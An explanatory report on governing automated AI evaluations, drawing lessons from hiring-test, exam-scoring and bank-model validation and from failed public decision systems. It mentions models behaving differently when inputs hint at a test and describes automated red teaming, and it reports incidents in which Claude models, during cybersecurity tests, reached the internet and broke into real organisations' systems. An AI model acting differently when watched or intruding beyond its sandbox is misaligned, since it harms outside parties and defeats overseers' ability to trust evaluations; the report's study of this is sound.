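# Governance requirements for scaling automated AI assessments: documentation, data governance and ethical review

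## Automated assessment and what changes when it is scaled up

An automated assessment is an evaluation of an AI system in which no person judges each answer. Software gives the system questions or tasks and records its answers, and a grader scores them. The grader can be a few lines of code that compare an answer with a key, but it is often a second AI model, called an LLM judge (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude). AI developers run these tests on their own models, and third-party evaluators run them on systems they neither built nor sell.

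Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses scores from automated assessments to help decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should address (*Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026). When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on such tests. The conventions for building these tests are much less settled than the practice of relying on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

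### From objective to report

Suppose a developer finishes a new version of its chat model every week and tests each version on 10,000 conversations, some of which its staff wrote and the rest of which they derived from real users' chats. The new version writes the next reply in each conversation, a different AI model grades the reply, and the developer releases the version if no more than 2% of the replies fail.

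The developer starts with an objective, meaning what it wants to know and why. "Is the model safe?" is too vague to test. "How often does it give harmful advice to someone describing a health problem?" is closer to testable, once someone has written down what counts as harmful. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, is easy to lose at this step. A test that counts only harmful advice gives a perfect score to a model that refuses to discuss health at all. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for outside researchers, therefore also calls for a count of needless refusals.

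Test items are the individual questions or tasks. In the example, an item is a conversation up to the user's latest message. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can inflate the score, so testers try to keep a held-out set of items that neither the model's developers nor the people tuning the test see and that are used only for the final measurement. Items should also be realistic, because models may behave differently when something in the input hints at a test. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists this problem among the common faults. Real conversations contain fewer such hints than invented ones, which is much of the reason test sets include personal data.

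Settings are the conditions under which a model attempts an item: the instructions it receives, how long it may reason, which tools it has, and the harness, the software around the model that passes it tasks and carries out its actions. OpenAI has observed that a harness that keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. Different settings also make scores from different companies hard to compare. After four developers released models in a single week, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) complained in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that laboratories reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings.

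The run produces transcripts, each a full record of what the tested system was given and what it did in one test. A transcript of a single chat reply is a page or two long, but one from an agent, a system that uses tools and takes many steps by itself, can be enormous. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and others, describes a test with 40 hacking challenges and ten attempts at each. The test allowed 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, or up to a billion in all.

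Next the grader scores each output, and aggregation combines the item scores into a headline number. The aggregation method affects what that number means. If a model succeeds on half of its attempts at every task, its mean score is 50%, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries is 97%, and its chance of succeeding all five times is 3%. All three correctly summarize the same ability, but a company choosing an unattended booking agent should care mostly about the last. Faulty items can also distort one summary more than another, since a single failed attempt is enough to fail a run of five. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of an airline customer-service test and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate the five-out-of-five performance of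 leading agents by nearly 50%.

A headline number also needs a margin of error. NIST has used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how statistical modelling can estimate that margin more precisely than current techniques often do. The assessment report then gives the number to managers deciding on a release, procurement staff, engineers building on the model, and regulators, none of whom took part in the test.

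### Fixed answers, open answers and AI probers

How much judgement the grader exercises depends on the kind of test. A fixed-answer test has a key, and the model picks from several options, gives a number, or writes code that either passes a set of checks or doesn't. Such tests are easy to grade and repeat, but they cover only what can be graded with a key.

Open-ended tests, like the developer's 10,000 conversations, have many acceptable answers, so the grader works from a rubric, a written scale that states what a reply must contain to earn each score. An AI grader can misread a rubric, much as an exam marker can. Anthropic therefore recommends checking graders against labels from human experts and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. It also lists using a model to grade itself or a related model as a common fault.

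In another kind of test, one AI agent probes another. The prober plays a user or an attacker, reads each reply and adapts its next message. When the aim is to provoke misbehaviour, testers call this automated red teaming. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) attribute its rise to the limits of manual red teaming, which needs skilled people and a lot of time and so can't keep pace with frequent releases. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of probes that got a forbidden response. Srivastava and colleagues warn that this rate may differ from one session to the next, and that it means little if the probes are unrelated to the system's job, for example if a tester asks a banking chatbot about some other subject. Nobody can inspect the test items beforehand, because the prober writes them during the test.

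Even the design of tests is now partly automated. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) describes one command that has Claude help build an evaluation inside a company's code, and another that has it improve the company's application against that evaluation, one change at a time. A person can still review every step, but the final score is calculated the same way whether or not anyone does.

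### What scale changes

A small team can read all of 200 outputs. In the example, reading 10,000 conversations a week at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or about a dozen people working full time, so people read a sample. Dubois and colleagues call reading everything impractical for large datasets and suggest choosing transcripts deliberately: borderline scores, extreme scores, suspiciously quick successes, and more than a proportional share of rare but serious cases such as mental health crises. Deliberate choice matters because random samples often miss rare faults. If ten of the 10,000 replies are dangerous and the grader has missed them, a random sample of 200 will contain none of the ten about four times in five. People would have to read roughly 2,600 randomly chosen replies to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

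Errors also stop averaging out when one AI grader replaces many human markers. Human markers err in different ways, so their errors partly cancel, though markers with the same training can share a bias. An AI grader makes the same error on every item of the kind that triggers it. Kirgis and colleagues cite two errors that running more items would not have corrected: a scoring bug in one benchmark that led to a 16% underestimate of a Claude model, and an overly strict answer range in another that led to a 17% underestimate.

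Grading more items can make things worse, because it shrinks the margin of error around a wrong number. Suppose that 3% of the new version's replies are harmful, and that the grader misses half of these and never flags a good one. The reported failure rate is then 1.5%, under the developer's bar of 2%. On 400 conversations, the 95% margin would run from about 0.7% to 3.2%, and a careful manager would hold off. On 10,000, it runs from about 1.3% to 1.8%. The result looks solid because the whole range is under the bar, so the model ships, even though the true rate is 3%. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often AI graders err, and the answers vary by task.

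As automated assessments accumulate logs, those logs can contain serious incidents that nobody has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached the open internet because of a misconfiguration and broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth incident in August, dating from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Evidence of the January break-in had gone unnoticed in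 the company's own files for some seven months, and few organisations could afford a search as large as the one Anthropic ran after finding it.

This delay also matters legally. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (The Next Web, 2026) pointed out that duties to report serious incidents, such as those in the EU's AI Act, begin when a company knows of one. An incident recorded only in a log that nobody has read therefore does not trigger them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the score reflects the ability), external validity (the ability carries over to real use) and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A company can now release a model and tell a regulator that it has met such requirements based on a score whose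 underlying evidence no person has looked at. This would have been negligence with a few hundred outputs, but with 10,000 a week it happens unless someone arranges for a person to check the evidence.

### Documentation, data governance and ethical review

Documentation here means keeping an evaluation record: the documents and logs that let someone else understand, check and repeat an evaluation. This is the main way to address the unseen evidence behind a release, since a manager or regulator who doubts the 1.5% can check the record. It also helps with the repeating grader error, provided the record covers the grader as well as the tested model. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision. With these, someone who spots one wrong score can find out why it was wrong and regrade the rest. The record should also state which transcripts people read and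 how they chose them, because "we reviewed a sample" could describe almost any number of transcripts, chosen in almost any way.

Data governance is the set of rules on where test items, user data and logs come from, who may see them, for what purpose and for how long. These rules matter more as logs accumulate. In the example, the logs grow by 520,000 graded conversations a year, some of which contain things that real people told a chatbot in confidence. Data governance also protects the test. In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) write that data stewards' duties include guarding evaluation data against misuse and renewing it as the world changes. They warn that even comparing several models' scores on the same data can be a step towards overfitting, where models improve on the test without improving at the task. A developer that checks 52 versions a year against one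 set of conversations takes this risk every week.

In an ethical review, people who are not doing the work decide whether it may proceed and under what conditions. This makes identifiable people responsible for what follows from an automatic score. Reviewers can't read 10,000 conversations, but they can decide whether the developer may use its customers' chats, whether a test may run with a live internet connection, how many transcripts a person must read before a release, and which result would stop the release.

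McGregor and Hostetler argued that manual reviews and documents, though necessary for many systems, are not sufficient, and that companies should turn requirements such as fairness into datasets and tests that run again after every change. Automated assessment would then serve as the governance itself. They have a point, since a policy document cannot detect bad replies. But their scheme still needs people to keep the test data away from the engineers, and a separate team to verify ethical as well as technical requirements. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company has data from a single country and plans to sell in 30. The verification team tries to block sales in the other 29, but management overrules it and the product is recalled. A better dataset would not have prevented the recall, because the verification team still could not have blocked those sales.

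### Why the practice comes from decisions about people

Institutions scored people by machine long before anyone scored a language model. High-stakes automated decision systems are software that makes or shapes decisions about people's jobs, credit, benefits, education, health or liberty. Someone who receives a wrong score from such a system can complain, appeal or sue, so employers, exam boards, banks and public agencies had reason to keep records, prove that a test measured what it should, and let outsiders check.

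AI testers have knowingly borrowed some ideas from other fields. Kirgis and colleagues take their validity terms from a 1963 work on measurement. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Civil rights organisations were among those who commented on NIST's draft guidance for testing language models, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

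A wrong result in a hiring test harms the person assessed, whereas a wrong result in an automated assessment of a model harms users and outsiders. When the developer's grader passes a version it should have failed, the model has no grievance, and the user who gets bad medical advice doesn't know that a test took place. Rights of notice and appeal expose many of the errors in decisions about people, but nobody holds those rights here. On the other hand, a developer can run a model through the same test a thousand times and change one detail at a time, which no job applicant would accept, so some errors are far easier to find if someone looks for them.

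The outsiders affected by an assessment may not even be customers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes reviews that found three organisations whose systems a Claude model had entered during testing. These organisations had no part in the test, and the run itself harmed them before any score could mislead anyone. Users whose chats became test items face a different risk. Nobody is grading them, but even a perfectly accurate result can expose what they wrote.

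## 1978 to 2026: validation rules for hiring tests, exam scoring and bank models

Employers, exam boards and banks had rules for checking scoring systems before anyone needed to check an AI grader. Their rules differ mainly because each field has something different to compare its scores with. Employers can see how the people they hired perform, and banks can see which borrowers default. Exam boards usually have nothing better than the mark a careful human reader would have given.

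### Hiring tests

In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against workplace discrimination, and three other federal agencies published a single set of rules for choosing among job applicants, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Guidelines apply to interviews and height requirements as well as written tests, so they already covered software when employers began using it to score applicants.

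An employer first counts whom a procedure selects. If the procedure selects one racial, ethnic or sex group at a much lower rate than another, it has an adverse impact, and the employer has to change it or produce evidence that it identifies people who can do the job. The employer's intentions don't matter at this stage. Lawyers call the resulting liability disparate impact. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how such claims have worked in court. Applicants show a large statistical gap caused by a specific policy, and the employer answers that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

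Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). If an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. This is below 0.80, so the employer has to justify the procedure. It would have needed to select 48 people from the second group to reach 0.80.

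This is a rough screen because it ignores the number of applicants. If a procedure selects six of ten applicants from one group and four of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67 and it fails, but a gap at least that big would occur about half the time if every applicant had an even chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 60% and 49% give a ratio of 0.82 and pass, even though chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap. The Guidelines therefore allow for statistical significance as well as the ratio.

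The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts, which matters when applying the rule to AI testing. Suppose the chat developer in the earlier example finds that 98% of English replies and 95% of Spanish replies are acceptable. The ratio is 0.97, which passes easily, yet Spanish speakers get unacceptable replies two and a half times as often as English speakers. The rule works for hiring, where New York City's audits of hiring software now use the same kind of ratio, but it is nearly useless for rare failures.

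An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact needs evidence of validity. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* has a section on each of the kinds it accepts:

- Criterion-related evidence links test scores to performance. A call centre might test 200 recruits, put the scores in a drawer, and check a year later whether the high scorers resolve more complaints.
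- Content evidence shows that the test is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist.
- Construct evidence shows that the test measures a trait such as patience, and also that the trait matters in this job. This usually takes the most work, because the employer has two claims to prove.

Most AI tests rely on something like content evidence, since their items resemble the work a model will do. But companies often report the results as measures of traits, such as reasoning or honesty, and claims about traits need construct evidence, which is harder to produce.

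Employers must keep figures on whom each procedure selects, broken down by group, though small firms may keep simpler records. Employers that rely on a validity study must also record how they analysed the job, whom they tested, what they compared the scores with, and which alternatives they considered. With these records, an investigator can redo the calculation years later.

### Whether the Guidelines still stand

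The Guidelines still applied to private employers in the summer of 2026, but the federal government was dismantling them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, its main argument is that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. The office would presume aptitude tests and background checks to be job-related, so only irrational or arbitrary ones could create liability.

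That would reverse the burden of proof. Under the 1978 rules, an employer with a ratio of 0.70 has to show that its test works, whereas under the opinion the rejected applicant has to show that the test makes no sense. The objection is to the liability rather than to validation as a method, so an employer who wants to know whether a test predicts performance still needs a study like the call centre's.

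On 24 June the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements, unchanged, until 30 June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. But days later the EEOC's agenda listed a final rule to rescind the Guidelines and a proposed rule to rescind those requirements. Constangy's *The Big Ten* includes both items. The law firm Seyfarth noted that existing requirements stay in effect until the commission acts. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review.

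The rules for federal agencies' own hiring changed sooner. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets them, announced that it had removed the Guidelines from its regulations to conform with the Justice Department's opinion. NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, dates the change to 31 July and expects little practical effect on private employers. Federal agencies must still use job-related procedures.

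In July the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual report that larger companies have had to file since 1966 on the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers. It argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and that the burden outweighs the benefit. Greene (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the public would know less about who holds which jobs. If the Guidelines were rescinded, applicants could still sue under the Civil Rights Act, but they would have a harder time if employers stopped collecting demographic data, because a disparate impact lawsuit starts with those figures.

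### Exam scoring

Software that scores essays, usually called a scoring engine, learns from essays that people have already marked. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations last revised in 2014, treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score. Evidence that an engine gives pupils adequate feedback on practice essays therefore does not show that it can be used to decide who graduates. When an algorithm scores complex answers, the Standards say testers should document what answers at each score level look like, the theoretical and empirical grounds for using the algorithm, and how accurate it is.

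The Standards set no numerical bar for any of this. David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and F. Jay Breyer, then at the testing company ETS, proposed some in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012):

- Weighted kappa between engine and human scores should be at least 0.70. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce: 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random pairing would give. The weighted version counts a miss by two points four times as heavily as a miss by one.
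- Agreement between engine and human should fall no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The standardised mean difference should be within 0.15. This is the engine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the human scores.

Weighted kappa is simple to calculate:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the paired scores) / (average squared gap if the same scores were paired at random)

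Suppose a human reader and an engine each give 100 essays a score from 1 to 4, with these results:

| Human score | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Engine gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The engine's scores and the human scores match exactly on 56 of the 100 essays, differ by one point on 40 and differ by two points on 4. The average squared gap is (40 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 100 = 0.56. Pairing the engine's scores with the human scores at random would give an average of 1.92. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.56 / 1.92 = 0.71, which just passes. The human average is 2.50 and the engine's is 2.44, with a standard deviation of 1.02, so the standardised mean difference is −0.06, which passes easily.

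Suppose a second human marks the same essays, uses each score as often as the first did, agrees exactly on 74 and differs by one point on the other 26. Kappa between the two humans is 0.88. The engine's kappa of 0.71 is 0.17 lower, well over the permitted gap of 0.10, so the engine fails. A company that reported only the 0.71 would be telling the truth but leaving out that the engine is clearly worse than a second human reader.

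The mean difference shows whether an engine scores too high or too low overall. An engine can rank essays almost correctly and still give everyone a third of a point too little, which would barely affect its kappa but would put many pupils below the pass mark. Williamson, Xi and Breyer set a tighter limit of 0.10 for subgroups of test-takers, because an engine can be fair on average while scoring one group too high and another too low.

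All three thresholds compare the engine's marks with human marks. Good essays tend to be longer, for example, so an engine that mostly rewards length may agree well with human readers until pupils find out and pad their essays. High agreement on last year's essays is therefore weak evidence of how well the engine will score essays by people who know how it works. AI developers face the same problem when they train a model against a grader.

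In 2024, Texas's education agency began using an automated scoring engine on a large scale for written answers on the state's school tests. The *Texas Tribune* reported in April that the engine had been trained on about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice, and that people would rescore about a quarter of its results. The agency expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to hire fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000.

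By then districts were already complaining. They had seen a jump in answers scored at zero after the agency tried the engine on tests taken in December 2023, and they suspected the software. The agency said that December's test-takers, many of whom are retaking an exam, differ from those in spring. Either could explain the rise in zeros. Having two people mark a random sample of the answers scored at zero, without seeing the engine's score, could show which explanation is right. Good agreement on spring answers would not settle the dispute, which is about whether the engine works on a different group of students.

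### Bank models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value their assets and estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, better known as SR 11-7. It covered any quantitative method that turned inputs into numerical estimates, even if the inputs were expert judgements. The regulators were as worried about banks using sound models for the wrong purpose as they were about errors in the models.

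A bank needed an inventory of all its models, including those under development and those recently retired. Each entry gave the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned checks, and how long the model was likely to remain valid. A variation that needed its own validation got its own entry. Regulators wanted banks to look for weaknesses shared by several models, such as reliance on the same doubtful assumption, and a bank couldn't find these without the inventory.

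Documentation had to let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked, what it assumed and where it failed. The regulators expected that developers who knew a model well might see little point in documenting it, so they told banks to provide incentives for doing so. Changes to a model's code needed approval and a log that auditors could check.

Independent validation meant a check by people who had not built the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. If the check found significant faults, the bank was to bar or tightly restrict the model's use until they were fixed. Banks also had to review every model at least once a year.

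SR 11-7's best-known idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC held that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and lacks influence if the head of trading can ignore them. To check for influence, the regulators suggested looking for cases where validation had changed a model or its use. This is a much better test than looking at an organisation chart, and an outsider could apply it to an AI company by asking which releases its evaluation team has delayed.

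The regulators also noticed that people who use a model seldom question results that help them. Similarly, the chat developer's staff will check the failed replies for grader errors if a version fails the 2% bar, but they have no reason to look for harmful replies the grader missed if the version passes.

Finally, banks had to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, for example by back-testing. Suppose a model predicts that a trading desk will lose more than $10 million on one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, the bank should see two or three such losses. If it sees ten, a correct model would have produced that result less than once in a thousand years of trading, so the bank should look for the fault. SR 11-7 states that results on held-out data are no substitute for back-testing. Held-out data come from the same period as the data used to build the model, and the bank needs to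 know how the model performs afterwards. AI developers mostly test on held-out data and do not make this later comparison.

### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. In the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, Guynn (2026) expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices.

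Most of the old ideas remain, but in weaker terms. Effective challenge still calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. An inventory is now "common industry practice", and documentation "helps". *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, finds that the new text puts less emphasis on the independence of validation. It contrasts the old detail on reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers with a new statement that the quality of validation depends on rigour and effectiveness, not on organisational structure. The new text also omits the detailed passages on checking computer code, analysing cases where staff overrode a model, and early-warning measures.

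Banks had complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, particularly to small banks, and a local lender with a few simple models probably doesn't need a separate validation department. But removing the structural test makes it harder for an outsider to notice that a check has become a formality, because a bank can show an examiner its reporting lines, whereas a claim of rigour is easy to make and takes an expert to disprove.

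SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI (systems that write text or make images) and agentic AI, because they are new and changing fast. An AI grader that scores a bank chatbot's replies fits the 2011 definition of a model, since its input is judgement and its output is a number. The 2026 guidance nevertheless excludes it, while covering much simpler statistical credit models. Banks must rely on their general risk management for what the guidance omits. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask the public about banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

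Seven months later, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for bank examiners. The title is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests ranking systems by the harm a failure could do rather than by their sophistication, since a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Under the framework, the scope, frequency and independence of validation may vary with how fast a system changes and whether it gives the same answer twice. Monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could do serious harm, which most headline scores for AI models leave out.

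### Stable models and visible outcomes

All three fields require people to state what a score is for, compare it with something the scoring system did not produce, and keep records that an outsider can follow. These duties carry over to automated assessment with little change. Effective challenge, which only the bank regulators spelled out, also carries over, because it concerns the people around a model and would work the same way for any system.

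The timetables carry over less well, because they depend on the system staying the same while someone studies it. The call centre's study takes a year, and a bank could go a year between reviews of a model. The chat developer releases a version every week, so by the end of a year-long study of one version, it would have released 51 more. But a developer can keep the same grader and rubric for months, validate them once, and treat any change as a new scoring engine that needs a new check. It can't do this if it rents the grader from a company that updates it without notice.

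Comparison with outcomes is even harder to adopt. Banks and employers have incomplete outcome data, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan or performed well in the job. The chat developer has even less. People who follow bad medical advice from a chatbot rarely report back, and the test conversations end with the model's reply, so there is no later outcome to check.

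That leaves exam scoring as the closest match, because exam boards also had to rely on human judgement, but their thresholds need adjusting before anyone applies them to rare failures. The grader described earlier misses half of the 3% of replies that are harmful and never flags a good one. It agrees with correct human labels on 98.5% of replies, but its kappa is only 0.66, so it narrowly fails the first threshold. Its standardised mean difference is about 0.09, comfortably within 0.15, even though it reports half the true rate of harm.

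## 2016 to 2021: failed public decision systems and the first impact assessments

Bank supervisors expected banks to validate a model before relying on it. Most public agencies that automated decisions about citizens in the 2010s had no such rule and depended on courts, ombudsmen and parliaments to catch mistakes afterwards. Inquiries in Australia, the Netherlands and England later showed that no one had noticed some of the faults, but that insiders had known about the most serious ones well before the public did.

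### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each fortnight's benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019 the government used an automated system, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to disprove it, and sent a bill to anyone who didn't.

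Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income for the 13 fortnights they then spend on benefits. The system averages their annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights, so it wrongly calculates that they failed to declare A$13,000 while on benefits.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

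The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but staff reviewed only the 20,000 or so most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details before raising a debt. From September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 letters a week. The overview in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) notes that only about 40% of people made contact during trials in 2015. Officials could therefore have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging alone, but nobody had properly evaluated the trials.

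They also had legal warnings. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing to ministers stated that the plan would need new legislation. The Cabinet paper in March left out averaging and stated that no legislation was required. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave him a new, favourable legal opinion, produced the 2014 one only when he pressed them, and gave a false explanation for the contradiction. He concluded that the system's rules matched the law, and ministers then cited his report against their critics.

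Meanwhile, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals were cancelling debts calculated by averaging income. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm concluded in draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it.

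Two lawsuits ended the practice. While defending them, the government asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion and learned in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the minister announced an end to debts based only on averaging. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission, which had far more documents, found dishonesty and collusion. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people referred to it of corrupt conduct.

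The court approved a further A$475 million in Robodebt compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

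About 583,000 Dutch households receive an allowance for formal childcare, according to the country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority's benefits office used a model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and staff investigated those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

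Staff, not the model, demanded the money, and they applied the law so strictly that a family could lose the whole year's allowance for failing to pay a small part of its own childcare costs. The Associated Press quoted a parliamentary committee's finding that an innocent administrative error could start a fraud investigation. Officials accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

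The regulator called the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Its chairman complained of being misled several times during the investigation, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the benefits office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. After a meeting in 2019, officials suggested leaving the memo unfiled to keep it out of answers to parliament and to freedom-of-information requests. Their superiors didn't object, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021), and the memo became public only by chance in October 2020.

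The courts had upheld the all-or-nothing repayments for years, until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019. The benefits office stopped using the model in July 2020, as the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2021) later told parliament. The committee published *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020) in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The regulator fined the finance ministry €2.75 million over the nationality data, then €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

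The tax authority still hasn't put its records in order. In October 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom discussed the regulator's new investigation in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025). The regulator had found that the tax authority could not justify about half of the algorithms examined, more than 50 in all. The tax authority thought it an exaggeration to call them illegal, because the regulator had expressed only serious doubts. The tax authority met a December 2025 deadline for a plan to test its selection tools. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, assessed the plan in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

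### The 2020 A-level algorithm

England cancelled its A-level exams, which largely decide university places, in spring 2020 because of Covid-19. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Expecting the estimates to be generous, Ofqual then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive:

share of a grade = past share + r × (share predicted for this year's pupils − share predicted for past pupils)

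The past share came from the school's results over the previous three years. Both predictions came from pupils' earlier exam results, and r was the fraction of this year's pupils with such results on record. Suppose 10% of a school's past pupils got an A*, the method predicts 14% for this year's pupils and 12% for past ones, and r is 0.9. The school then gets 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8%, or three A*s in a class of 25, which go to the three pupils its teachers ranked highest. Nothing else about a pupil's own work in the subject counted, so a brilliant pupil at a school that had never had an A* was unlikely to get one.

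The formula doesn't work for very small classes, so Ofqual used teachers' estimates alone for groups of about five or fewer and combined them with the formula for groups of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and the proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives.

When results came out on 13 August, about 280,000 grades, or 39%, were below the teachers' estimates. Protests followed, and four days later Ofqual and the government gave pupils the teachers' estimate wherever it was higher. The share of top grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, so Ofqual had been right that the teachers' estimates were generous.

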